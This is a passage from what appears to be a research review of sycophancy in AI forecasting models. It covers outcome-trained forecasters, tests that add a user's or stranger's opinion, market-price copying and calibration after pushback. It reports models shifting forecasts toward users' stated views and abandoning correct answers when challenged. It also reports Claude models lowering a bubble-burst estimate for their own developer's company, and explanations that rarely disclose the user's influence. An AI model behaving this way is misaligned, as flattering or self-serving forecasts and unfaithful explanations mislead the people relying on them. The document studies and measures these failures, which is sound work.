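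OpenForecaster still often chose the most prominent answer when the news passages mentioned several. For example, it predicted that Chelsea would play Bayern Munich in the 2025 Club World Cup, although the passages also named the correct opponent, Benfica. A user who names an answer makes it prominent, so this weakness could look like deference even if the model gave no special weight to who was speaking.

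### Consistency on long-term questions

Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster contradicted itself less often, in addition to being better calibrated on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They tested its consistency with yes-or-no questions about events as late as 2028, too far off to score, and ten checks that a coherent set of probabilities must pass. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. One measure of inconsistency, based on the profit a bettor could make from contradictory odds, fell by 44%, and a second, statistical measure fell by 19%.

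The rewording check is the closest to an opinion test, because both change the prompt without changing the event. Rewording inconsistency fell by 50% on the betting measure and 27% on the statistical one. A model that is less sensitive to irrelevant wording might also be less sensitive to an irrelevant remark, so this is modest evidence for resistance, but the reworded questions contain no user opinion for the model to agree with.

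Weighing a user's opinion correctly requires conditional judgements, such as how likely the policy is to succeed given that this minister predicts success. On two checks of conditional probabilities, the betting measure improved by 23% and 13%, and the statistical measure hardly changed. The two measures improved much more, by 64% and 31%, on a related check of whether today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning whether some other event had happened. So training seems to have improved some, but not all, of the reasoning that an opinion prompt requires.

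### What the prompts contained

In the later paper *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to gather its own evidence by searching the web, reading pages and looking up financial data, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. They built it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

| Training experiment | Contents of the prompt | User's opinion |
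|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Yes-or-no question and news headlines | None described |
| Chandak and colleagues | Question, background, rules for deciding the result, up to five news passages, explanation of the score | None in the published prompts |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Yes-or-no question and information from before the forecast date | None described |
| Afifi and colleagues | Yes-or-no question, rules for deciding the result, forecast date, instructions for using the search tools | None described |

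Training on neutral prompts does not determine how a model responds to prompts that state a user's opinion. However, the neutral prompts do contain other people's opinions, because they include news articles that quote people making predictions. Chandak and colleagues published a sample prompt about a disease outbreak in the Americas. One of its five passages comes from a research firm that predicts slower growth across most of Latin America. From thousands of such articles, a model could learn that ministers usually predict success for their own policies and that these predictions are weak evidence that the policies will succeed.

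That lesson would help a model resist the minister only if the model treated "I am the minister and this will work" like a newspaper report that the minister said it would work. A developer could test this before and after outcome training, using Atwell and colleagues' comparison of a third party's opinion with the user's own.

OpenForecaster's prompt also includes the formula for the Brier score and an instruction to maximise the model's score. The model sometimes refers to this in its reasoning. On a question about which Australian state a storm would reach, it wrote that a higher probability would improve its score if the answer was right and reduce it if the answer was wrong, then settled on 60%. The model may give honest probabilities partly because the prompt describes the score, which an ordinary user would never mention. Removing those lines from a prompt that contains a user's opinion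 would test this.

Instructions can also make a forecaster look more resistant than its training made it. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes another forecasting agent trained with reinforcement learning. The agent receives a long set of rules, including one to move away from the base rate "only as far as the evidence justifies". A model that applied this rule to a user's remark would resist uninformed opinions. A test of the training's effect therefore needs either a version without such instructions or a model without the forecasting training that receives the same ones.

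A user's opinion can also affect the forecast through the model's searches. A model that hears the minister's prediction might search for signs that the policy is working and raise its forecast because of the real articles it finds. That increase could be reasonable given what the model read, even though the opinion biased which articles it found. Testers could detect this by comparing both the searches and the final probabilities between the neutral prompt and the opinion prompt.

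### Copying other people's forecasts

Researchers have tested how forecasters do when shown one kind of outside opinion, the market price. Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training because access to it changed the scores so much. Without the price, their trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 test questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, partly because the team excluded questions on which the market was already nearly certain. With the price available, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189.

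Access to the price improved the 35-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.04 both before and after outcome training. This is the closest these experiments come to testing how the model responds to an opinion, and it gives no sign that training made the model less receptive to an outside forecast. Training should not have had that effect, because the price was more accurate than the model. The result is also limited as evidence about users, because it measures the improvement in score rather than how far the forecasts moved, and the models got the price from a tool, not from someone who wanted them to agree.

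General-purpose models behave similarly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models stay close to the market's probabilities when the prompt includes market data. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench, a public benchmark that gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always saying 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average these models lost accuracy by departing from it.

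Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. In 77 forecast sets, the correlation with the market price was above 0.95. Dominus points out that this doesn't prove the models copied the price, since a model could reach a similar number independently or look up a newer price.

Developers can strengthen a model's habit of copying other people's forecasts by rewarding it for matching market prices instead of outcomes. Prices are available immediately and are less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes this choice as trading variance for bias, because the model also inherits the market's mistakes. Heavily traded questions also attract a lot of published commentary, so the easiest way to match the price may be to find someone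 else's forecast and repeat it. A model that learned to do this would do well on a presidential election and badly on a housing policy that nobody has bet on. If the minister's prediction were the only forecast available for that policy, the model might adopt it.

A forecaster should give a prediction market price of 80% much more weight than a user who says "I'd put it at 80%", even though the two look similar in a prompt. Tests that compare the effect of a stranger's opinion with that of the user's could usefully add the price from a busy prediction market, keeping the number the same in each case. A good forecaster should move most of the way towards the market price but only a little towards either person's estimate, unless it knows something about that person's record. A model that moves as far for the user as for the market has learned to copy numbers regardless of their source.

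### How well AI systems forecast now

In the newest comparison with people, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

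In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments. The top system, from Cassi AI, generates search queries, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. A user's opinion could influence any of these stages, so results from a single 8- or 14-billion-parameter forecaster may not apply to systems like this.

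Deferring to the user also reduces accuracy more when the system is a better forecaster. If the system has already read the relevant news, the user's remark is more likely to add nothing, so the correct shift in log-odds is smaller.

### The case for much more outcome training

Much recent reinforcement learning has rewarded models for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Forecasting could extend this kind of training to most of the questions on which people want advice, because nearly every decision depends on what will happen next. A developer who wants a model to give good advice could reward it for predicting what actually happened. Without outcomes, the developer has to reward either agreement with the current expert consensus or answers that users like.

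The argument works best for questions with a public result. If the minister drops the housing policy after a pessimistic forecast, nobody finds out whether it would have met its target. Personal decisions are harder still, because the outcome of a question such as "If I take this job, will I regret it?" is the user's own later opinion. Liang and colleagues found with simulated shoppers that a later opinion is better than an immediate rating, but people also defend choices they have made. A model trained on such questions could learn that users who badly want a job seldom admit to regretting it, and so give them an encouraging forecast.

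Unlike the current training sets, a set of personal questions would include users' opinions alongside what happened afterwards, because people who ask whether they will regret a decision usually reveal which answer they want. If the recorded outcomes were reliable, such as whether someone who accepted a job was still in it a year later, the model could learn how much weight to give users' hopes as evidence.

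## Probability forecasts before and after a user gives an opinion

In the published experiments closest to the minister's question, researchers asked general-purpose models the same forecasting question with and without someone's opinion. The results show how far an opinion moves ordinary models' forecasts, but they can't show what outcome training does. They also give a reason to doubt that better calibration alone would stop forecasts from moving.

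### Suggestions about how a conversation will end

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, gave four models 800 unfinished conversations and asked them to predict how each conversation would end. In one example, two people are dividing up supplies for a camping trip, and the model must predict whether both will be satisfied. The team asked each question alone, then with a user suggesting the right answer, then with the user suggesting a wrong one. They ran the same test on 3,900 knowledge and reasoning questions with fixed answers.

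| Task | Model | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 17% | 93% |
| Forecasting | Mistral 7B | 51% | 11% | 92% |
| Forecasting | Mixtral 8x22B | 58% | 19% | 87% |
| Forecasting | Qwen2 72B | 55% | 34% | 73% |
| Question answering | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| Question answering | Mixtral 8x22B | 55% | 48% | 85% |
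| Question answering | Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 39% | 89% |

Wrong suggestions hurt performance much more in forecasting than in question answering. Llama dropped 45 percentage points in forecasting and 16 in question answering, and Mixtral dropped 38 and 7. Sicilia and colleagues suspect the difference is due to the randomness of future events. A chemistry question has a fixed answer even if the model doesn't know it, but the outcome of a half-finished negotiation is still undecided.

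The models may also have had less information to work with. Without a suggestion they were right only 51–62% of the time, so many of their forecasts were probably near 50%, where a small shift reverses a yes-or-no answer. A log-odds shift of 0.5 against the model's view takes a 55% forecast to 43%, changing a yes to a no, but takes a 90% forecast only to 85%. The same amount of deference would therefore reverse more answers in forecasting. Comparing probabilities can separate these explanations, which counting changed answers can't do.

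The user's stated confidence had little effect on accuracy. When the user was wrong, Qwen2 was right 35% of the time if the user claimed to be about 80% sure and 38% if the user claimed to be about 20% sure. For the other three models, the gap was less than two points. On a yes-or-no question, a user who is 20% sure of the wrong answer is giving the right answer an 80% chance, so taken literally, the low-confidence suggestions should have raised accuracy. However, 20% confidence is hard to take literally from a user who has just said "I think the answer is yes." The models seem to have reacted to the answer the user named and mostly ignored the stated confidence.

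Reading the model's explanations wouldn't have helped much in detecting the influence of the user's suggestion either. Only 1.5% of the explanations the team checked mentioned the suggestion as a reason. Six graduate students rated how likely Qwen2's explanations were to change their minds, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between explanations written with and without a wrong suggestion.

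### Adjusting a model's confidence for what the user said

A model's confidence might still protect users if it showed when the model had adopted their opinion. Sicilia and colleagues estimated the probability that each answer was right and calculated a Brier score for that estimate, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When every suggestion was wrong, the score for estimates based on the models' stated confidence improved from 0.274 to 0.198, even though the models' forecasts had become much worse.

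The score can improve even when the forecasts get worse, because it measures how well confidence predicts the model's errors. Across the four models, accuracy averaged 56% without a suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. Someone who always gave the average accuracy as their confidence would see their score improve from about 0.25 (0.56 × 0.44) without suggestions to 0.16 (0.20 × 0.80) with them, because a model that is usually wrong is easier to predict than one that is right about half the time. But the team refitted its estimates to known outcomes for each mix of users, which someone asking a single question can't do.

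The refitting used Platt scaling, a standard way to turn a raw signal of confidence into a probability. Write Z for the signal, such as the probability that the model assigned to its own words, and P for the probability that the answer is right:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = αZ + β

The constants α and β come from a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The team's own method, SyRoUP (sycophancy-robust uncertainty estimation through Platt scaling), also takes account of what the user did:

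ln(P/(1 − P)) = (α + a)Z + (β + b)

Here a and b depend on whether the user made no suggestion, made one without stating confidence, claimed 20% confidence or claimed 80%. The same signal from the model can therefore imply a lower chance of being right after a user makes a confident suggestion.

SyRoUP helped when users' stated confidence was calibrated. Using the probability the model assigned to its own words, it explained 5.0% of the variation in whether forecasts were right, while ordinary Platt scaling explained none. When users' confidence carried no information, SyRoUP explained only 0.2%.

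SyRoUP adjusts the confidence attached to the model's answer, but not the answer itself. If the minister's optimism turns a "no" into a "yes", SyRoUP can attach a lower confidence to the "yes", but it can't recover the forecast the model would have given the official. It also needs outcomes from earlier users who behaved like the minister.

### Showing models the crowd's forecast

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They then gave the models the human participants' median forecast and asked for an update. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15.

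Averaging the model's first forecast with the crowd's median would have scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, significantly better than the models' own updated forecasts. The models benefited from seeing the crowd's forecast but weighed it slightly worse than a simple average would have.

Both models moved further when the crowd disagreed with them more, with a correlation between the size of the disagreement and the size of the update of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. Sensible and sycophantic forecasters would both do this. The correlation would be 1 for a model that always closed a tenth of the gap, and also for one that always closed nine-tenths, so a tester needs to know what fraction of the gap the model closes to detect sycophancy. Closing half the gap worked well with a tournament median but would be far too much for a stranger's guess.

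Schoenegger and colleagues also gave the models advice that ordinary users don't give. They mentioned research suggesting that single forecasters rarely beat the crowd, and they warned against giving the crowd's median too little or too much weight. This advice may partly explain why the models used the median well.

The same paper gives a reason to include a neutral prompt in every test. In a separate study, twelve models that had not been told what to expect gave an average forecast of 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. A high forecast given to an optimistic user is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy unless the tester knows what the model would have forecast without the user's opinion.

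### Separating the user's opinion from a stranger's

*BASIL* (Atwell and colleagues, revised 2026) measured shifts in probability directly. It gave models three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, and judging whether an action was moral or behaviour was socially acceptable. Only the conversation task is forecasting, but the published shifts combine all three.

Each question came with a piece of evidence that was supposed to make the outcome more likely. In a question about a negotiation, for example, the evidence might be that both sides are willing to compromise. For social acceptability, the evidence was the country. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the other two tasks, and two human annotators checked a sample. On average, they accepted 92% of the evidence about morality but only 77% of the evidence about conversations, so some of the forecasting questions probably included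 evidence that shouldn't have changed the forecast.

The team then asked for the probability of the outcome in three ways. The neutral prompt began "Suppose we know that the following happens" and gave the evidence. In the third-party prompt, a named person, such as Emma, believed in the outcome because of that evidence. The user prompt replaced the name with "I".

The table gives the average log-odds shifts when each model answered once, with the randomness in its output turned off. The third column converts the total shift into the forecast a model would give if it had started at 50%.

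| Model | Total shift: neutral to user's opinion | 50% becomes | Neutral to third party's opinion | Third party's to user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 76% | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 65% | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 63% | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 60% | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 57% | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 54% | 0.083 | 0.069 |

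(The two partial shifts don't always add up to the total. The team may have had to leave out or adjust answers of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite.)

If these averages applied to the housing policy, the minister's opinion would raise a 40% forecast to about 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 54% for Llama 3.2 3B and about 68% for Llama 3.2 1B.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 3B have fairly similar total shifts, but for very different reasons. GPT-4o mini moved almost as far for Emma as for the user, so it seems to give weight to opinions in general. Llama 3.2 3B didn't move toward Emma's opinion at all, but moved by 0.624 when the same words came from the user, which multiplies the odds by almost 1.9. A shift that large would be justified as evidence only if users were much better informed than the people they mention, and nothing in the prompt suggests that they are.

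The third-party prompt is an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, someone who mentions only Emma's opinion may be hinting that they share it. If the model responds to that hint, its forecast in the third-party prompt may already be sycophantic, and the last column would then understate sycophancy.

The neutral prompt presents the evidence as a known fact, while the other two prompts present it only as somebody's reason for an opinion. A model might give the evidence less weight in that form and lower its forecast, which would hide part of the shift toward the opinion. This effect could explain the slightly negative third-party shifts of the two Llama models. It doesn't change the last column, which compares two prompts that differ only in who holds the opinion.

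In an alternative version of the test, only the conversation task stated the evidence as a fact in all three prompts. The total shift across the three tasks was larger for four of the six models, rising to 0.283 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.894 for GPT-4o mini. However, this version asked how many times out of ten the model would predict the outcome, and the answers were much less consistent with one another. Llama 3.2 1B moved away from the user's opinion by 0.802.

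Even with the original wording, small models' results depended heavily on how the team collected the answers. When the team allowed some randomness and asked each question five times, Llama 3.2 1B's total shift fell from 1.161 to 0.505 and Mistral's from 0.641 to 0.171. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, at 0.176. The models always had to reply with only a number. Outcome-trained forecasters normally reason before they answer, which could make them more or less resistant to a user's opinion.

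Replacing "I believe" with "I'm pretty sure" also increased Llama 3.2 3B's total shift, from 0.551 to 1.11. Starting from a 50% forecast, the larger shift would move the model to 75% instead of 63%.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) extends the third-party control on factual questions by attributing the same wrong answer to the user, a friend or another person, an expert, or a reference source. It also includes prompts in which a source and the user disagree. In a forecasting version, Emma could expect the policy to succeed while the user expects it to fail. If nothing suggests that either is better informed, their opinions should cancel out, and any lean toward the user would be sycophancy. The tester wouldn't need to decide how much an opinion should change the forecast.

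### Shifts in newer models, and shifts with other causes

Most of the models that Atwell and colleagues tested are small, and all are now old, but newer models do not clearly shift less. In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues found that Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts toward doubtful users. If the neutral forecast were 50%, these moves would be log-odds shifts of 0.45–0.71, about the same as for Llama 3.2 3B. However, Phan and colleagues had picked questions on which models were easy to move.

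The direction of the opinion matters too, since the same three models hardly moved their forecasts toward the views of users who expected the event. In *BASIL*, the user always agreed with the evidence, so the results can't show what happens when a user doubts an outcome that the evidence supports.

*SWAY* (2026) proposes comparing a model's responses to opposite opinions, instead of comparing them with its response to a neutral prompt. It divides the probability that the model supports a claim when the user leans toward it by the probability when the user leans against it, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the score. This removes any effect of merely mentioning an opinion. But comparing only optimists with pessimists would hide an imbalance like the one in *CheatBench*.

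A ratio of probabilities also depends on whether the tester asks about success or failure. Suppose a model gives a policy a 60% chance of success when the user is an optimistic minister and 30% when the user is a pessimistic one. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If the tester asks about failure instead, the same forecasts are 40% for the optimist and 70% for the pessimist. The ratio of the larger to the smaller is then 1.75, and its logarithm is 0.56. The difference in log-odds is 1.25 for both questions.

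A forecast can also change after a user's remark for reasons other than agreement with the user. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The user said that they might invest in a particular AI company, and that this made sense only if the bubble didn't burst soon. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another company. The user had the same hope in each case, so sycophancy can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues attribute it to the models' own values, though some models interpreted the question as being about the particular company.

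Phan and colleagues used a version of this question in *CheatBench* and treated a lower probability of a crash as a shift toward the investor's interests. In an earlier screening, they also tried a short-seller, who would profit from a crash. Every model lowered its estimate for that user too, although sycophancy alone would have raised it. A log-odds shift therefore counts as sycophancy only if it changes direction with the user's opinion or interests, so a good test includes users on both sides.

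### Why recalibration leaves the shift unchanged

A model could become much better calibrated on neutral prompts without becoming any less sycophantic. When Atwell and colleagues corrected their models' probabilities after the models had answered, the shifts toward the user's opinion hardly changed, which follows from the algebra of the correction.

The researchers used known outcomes to fit a curve that corrects the probabilities a model gave before seeing any evidence. This cut the average Brier score from 0.296 to 0.158. They had no known outcomes for the forecasts the model made after seeing the evidence, so they multiplied the odds of those forecasts by the same factor by which the curve had changed the starting odds.

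In log-odds, multiplying by a factor means adding a constant. Write n for the log-odds on the neutral prompt, u for the log-odds on the opinion prompt, and c for the correction. The corrected shift is

(u + c) − (n + c) = u − n

The correction cancels because it depends only on the starting probability, which is the same whatever the user says. For example, if a model's starting probability is 50% but such events happen 30% of the time, the correction is −0.85 in log-odds. If the model's forecasts are 60% on the neutral prompt and 72% on the opinion prompt, the corrected forecasts are about 39% and 52%. The log-odds shift between the two prompts is 0.54 both before and after the correction.

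| Model | Total shift before correction | Total shift after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 1.150 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.402 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.315 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The results match the algebra closely. The remaining differences probably come from forecasts at or near 0% and 100%, where adding a constant to the log-odds doesn't work properly. When the team asked each question five times, the largest difference was 0.048, for Mistral.

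Other kinds of correction don't cancel. Correcting an overconfident model means multiplying its log-odds by a factor below one, which moves them closer to zero. Halving every log-odds would halve the shift toward the user's opinion, but it would also halve the model's response to good evidence, so the opinion would carry as much weight relative to the evidence as before.

Much of what OpenForecaster learned was to be less confident, so an outcome-trained forecaster may move less toward a user's opinion without having become more sceptical of users. Suppose that before training a user's opinion moved the model by 0.6 and a solid piece of news moved it by 1.2, and that after training the figures were 0.3 and 0.6. The model would move half as far toward the user as before, but it would still treat the opinion as worth half as much as the news. By measuring the response to both, a tester could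 tell whether training had made the model more sceptical of users or just more cautious.

A correction in the style of SyRoUP wouldn't cancel either, because its constants depend on what the user did. To correct forecasts rather than confidence in an answer, it would need separate constants for optimistic and pessimistic users, so that it could subtract the average shift toward each group. Estimating those constants would require outcomes from questions with users' opinions attached, and a developer with that data could include the opinions in outcome training instead.

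Recalibration did reduce another measure, Bayesian error, which is the gap between a model's forecast and the one its other answers imply. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance of a deal and estimates that both sides are twice as likely to be willing to compromise if there will be a deal as if there won't. By Bayes' rule, its forecast should rise to 57% once it is told that both sides are willing to compromise. If it forecasts 65% instead, the error is 8 points.

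The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of the model's forecast and of its Bayesian answer, so the log-odds gap between them stays the same. The gap in percentage points can change, because the same log-odds gap covers fewer points near 0% and 100%. The fall in Bayesian error therefore doesn't mean that the models had become more consistent in log-odds.

A drop in extreme answers probably explains some of the improvement. The share of Bayesian answers that were exactly 0 or 1 fell from 16.7% before the correction to 4.9% after it. Such answers can make the error very large if the model gives a moderate forecast. Removing them makes the forecasts more sensible, but it doesn't make the model less responsive to the user's opinion.

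### When agreeing with the user reduces error

Agreeing with the user sometimes brought a model closer to its own Bayesian answer, when the model had reacted too weakly to the evidence. In the deal example, the Bayesian answer is 57%. If the model says 50% on the neutral prompt, an opinion that adds 0.3 to its log-odds moves it to 57% and removes the error. If it starts at 65%, the same opinion moves it to about 72% and almost doubles the error.

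Atwell and colleagues found this pattern when they separated cases where a model had already overreacted to the evidence from cases where it had underreacted. When Llama 3.2 3B moved toward the user, its error rose by 21 points if it had overreacted and fell by 9 points if it had underreacted. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding changes were a 3-point rise and a 9-point fall. Across all cases the two effects partly cancelled, and only the two Llama models had a significant increase in error.

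Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If a forecast is already too high and the user's opinion raises it further, the error has to grow. The experiment measures only how large the change is and how the two effects balance. The team describes the improvements as right for the wrong reason, which seems fair. They don't come from a better reading of the evidence, and an opinion in the other direction would probably have increased the error.

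The Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion. It is the forecast a model should give after learning only about the willingness to compromise, so a model that correctly gave some weight to a knowledgeable user would appear to make an error. Leaving out the opinion is reasonable when it is a stranger's bare opinion, but the measure is a poor guide to how far a model should move for someone with inside knowledge, such as a minister who has seen the department's figures.

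### Training a model toward its own Bayesian answers

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to be more consistent, using two methods. For BayesSFT, they selected 600 examples in which the model's neutral forecast was already close to its Bayesian answer, and trained it to give that forecast on the neutral, third-party and user prompts alike. For BayesDPO, a form of preference training, they showed the model pairs of possible forecasts and trained it to prefer the one closer to the Bayesian answer, instead of one chosen by a person.

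| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Total shift | 50% becomes | Neutral to third party's opinion | Third party's to user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.161 | 76% | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.776 | 68% | 0.657 | 0.120 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.696 | 67% | 0.294 | 0.408 |

BayesSFT reduced the difference between the effects of a user's opinion and a third party's from 1.163 to 0.120, largely by making the model respond to the third party, whose effect rose from about zero to 0.657. A user's opinion would still move a 50% forecast to 68%, so a tester who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that the training had almost cured sycophancy.

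The rise is surprising, because the training examples had the same correct answer whether or not anyone gave an opinion. The model may have learned to treat "Emma believes" and "I believe" alike, since those prompts are almost identical, but not to treat the differently worded neutral prompt the same way.

The fall in the total shift is also uncertain for BayesSFT. When the team asked each question five times, the total shift was 0.505 for the untrained model and 0.774 after BayesSFT, so training appeared to increase it. For the single-answer test, an appendix lists the shift after BayesSFT as 0.030, which is probably a mistake, since the partial shifts in the main results add up to 0.777. BayesDPO reduced the total shift in both tests, from 1.161 to 0.696 with single answers and from 0.505 to 0.344 with five.

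Both methods reduced Bayesian error when the team asked each question five times. With BayesSFT, the model became more consistent with its own Bayesian answers on average, but it also moved further toward the user's opinion. A developer who tracked only the error would have missed that shift.

Neither method is outcome training, because the reward never depends on what happened. Like other methods of training against pressure, both include opinions in the training prompts, but they always treat those opinions as worthless. Outcome training would instead reward a model for trusting users who were often right.

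## Calibration after a user pushes back

After hearing 40%, the minister might reply that the forecast is too low. The model then has to keep its forecast or revise it. Researchers have tested this kind of pushback on factual questions and found that models often abandon correct answers without a matching drop in confidence. None of these tests used an outcome-trained forecaster, but one checked whether a confidence score fitted before any pushback still works afterwards, which is part of what a developer would want to know about outcome training.

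### Calibration error at each turn

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7–9 billion parameters short factual questions and then challenged their answers. They picked each challenge at random from eight messages. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), one was rude, one claimed that most people would disagree, and one suggested a different answer. The models had to reply in a few words, so they had no room to argue.

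The team challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a bare challenge carried no information about whether the model had made a mistake (its likelihood ratio was 1). A model could therefore ignore it without losing accuracy.

The team then measured calibration error separately at each turn. They sorted that turn's answers into groups with similar confidence. Write n for the number of answers in a group and N for the number at that turn:

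calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

The table gives this error on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how confident it is. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. DCal and MTCal are small networks the team trained to estimate confidence.

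| Confidence measure | Llama 3.1 8B: first answer | After pushback | Qwen2.5 7B: first answer | After pushback | Gemma 2 9B: first answer | After pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.43% | 26.41% | 24.10% | 33.38% | 10.20% | 15.46% |
| Stated confidence | 21.96% | 41.72% | 43.58% | 58.23% | 26.41% | 30.92% |
| P(True) | 22.87% | 32.47% | 31.38% | 38.27% | 25.72% | 27.40% |
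| DCal | 6.60% | 21.29% | 7.98% | 14.48% | 14.67% | 16.42% |
| MTCal | 5.04% | 2.31% | 7.72% | 3.05% | 8.33% | 9.15% |

Llama's sequence likelihood was quite well calibrated for first answers, but after one follow-up message its calibration error quadrupled and the model became overconfident. It gave up many correct answers and corrected far fewer wrong ones. Across three sets of questions, Llama had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

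Calibration error doesn't directly measure how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. If Llama's confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, the error could have stayed low even though it would have abandoned just as many correct answers.

### What the trained calibrators learned

MTCal uses the language model's internal activations to estimate confidence in an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained it on conversations about 800 questions. The training target for each answer was the accuracy of answers from the same turn that had a similar sequence likelihood.

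DCal's training data included the pushback, and its input included the conversation so far, so its results don't show whether calibration learned on neutral prompts survives pushback. For Llama, its error was low on first answers and more than three times as high on second ones. The team trained DCal to minimise calibration error over all turns combined, which doesn't specifically reward good calibration at each turn.

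In a combined calibration figure, underconfidence on first answers can cancel overconfidence on second answers, just as errors for optimistic users can cancel errors for pessimistic ones. The comparison of DCal with MTCal therefore supports checking calibration at each turn, but it provides no evidence about transfer from neutral prompts.

MTCal's improvement is smaller on the Brier score. Over all turns, Llama's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.222 with sequence likelihood to 0.200 with MTCal. The confidence levels became much more accurate on average but still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. A version of MTCal trained only on TriviaQA worked almost as well on science questions and on questions from real web searches.

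Like SyRoUP, MTCal leaves the language model unchanged, so it corrects the confidence score but does not stop the model from yielding to the user. In one conversation, the model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gave this answer a confidence of 0.65. The confidence rose to 0.75 as the model kept its answer through two challenges. The model then switched to Henry of Grosmont, and the confidence fell to 0.44. A user who saw the score would have had some warning, but would still have received the wrong answer.

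The distinction is less clear for a yes-or-no forecast, because the answer is a probability that a calibrator could correct. But if the language model moved to 60% after the minister objected, any explanation it gave would still be an argument for 60%, even if a calibrator corrected the number.

Damani and colleagues instead trained the language model to state its own confidence, which worked better than a separate classifier on ordinary questions. Because this training changes the model itself, it could also change how readily the model gives in when a user pushes back.

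### Using confidence to resist pushback

Zhang and colleagues also built ConfChat, which uses MTCal's confidence to choose what the model writes. At each step, ConfChat takes the model's five likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words). Write p for the probability the model gives to a token and c for MTCal's confidence in it:

score = 0.4p + 0.6c

After the user pushes back, ConfChat scores the candidate tokens again. If a token was also a candidate in the first turn, ConfChat adds its earlier score to the new one. It then chooses the token with the highest total.

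With ConfChat, Llama's accuracy stayed fairly stable over five turns. ConfChat did better than a system prompt that warned the model that users might mislead it, and better than a method that inserted confidence scores into the conversation. Llama's first answers also became slightly more accurate, by 1.3% on average.

Adding a model's earlier score to its new one favours the first answer even when the user is right. In an invented example, a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, with a score of 0.70 for Sydney and 0.30 for Canberra. The user explains that Parliament sits in Canberra, and the scores become 0.35 and 0.65. The totals are 1.05 for Sydney and 0.95 for Canberra, so the model still answers Sydney. The experiment couldn't have detected this problem, because none of the eight messages gave the model a reason to change its mind.

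Other methods of reducing sycophancy risk making a model less responsive to evidence as well as to opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compares how often a model adopts a position when the user endorses it with how often it does so when a source described as reliable endorses it. Among open-weight models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.90. The comparison included models that researchers had made less sycophantic with prompts or by altering their activations. A forecaster that learned to resist opinions in this way might ignore both the minister's opinion and the results of the minister's pilot scheme.

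### What makes a model change its answer

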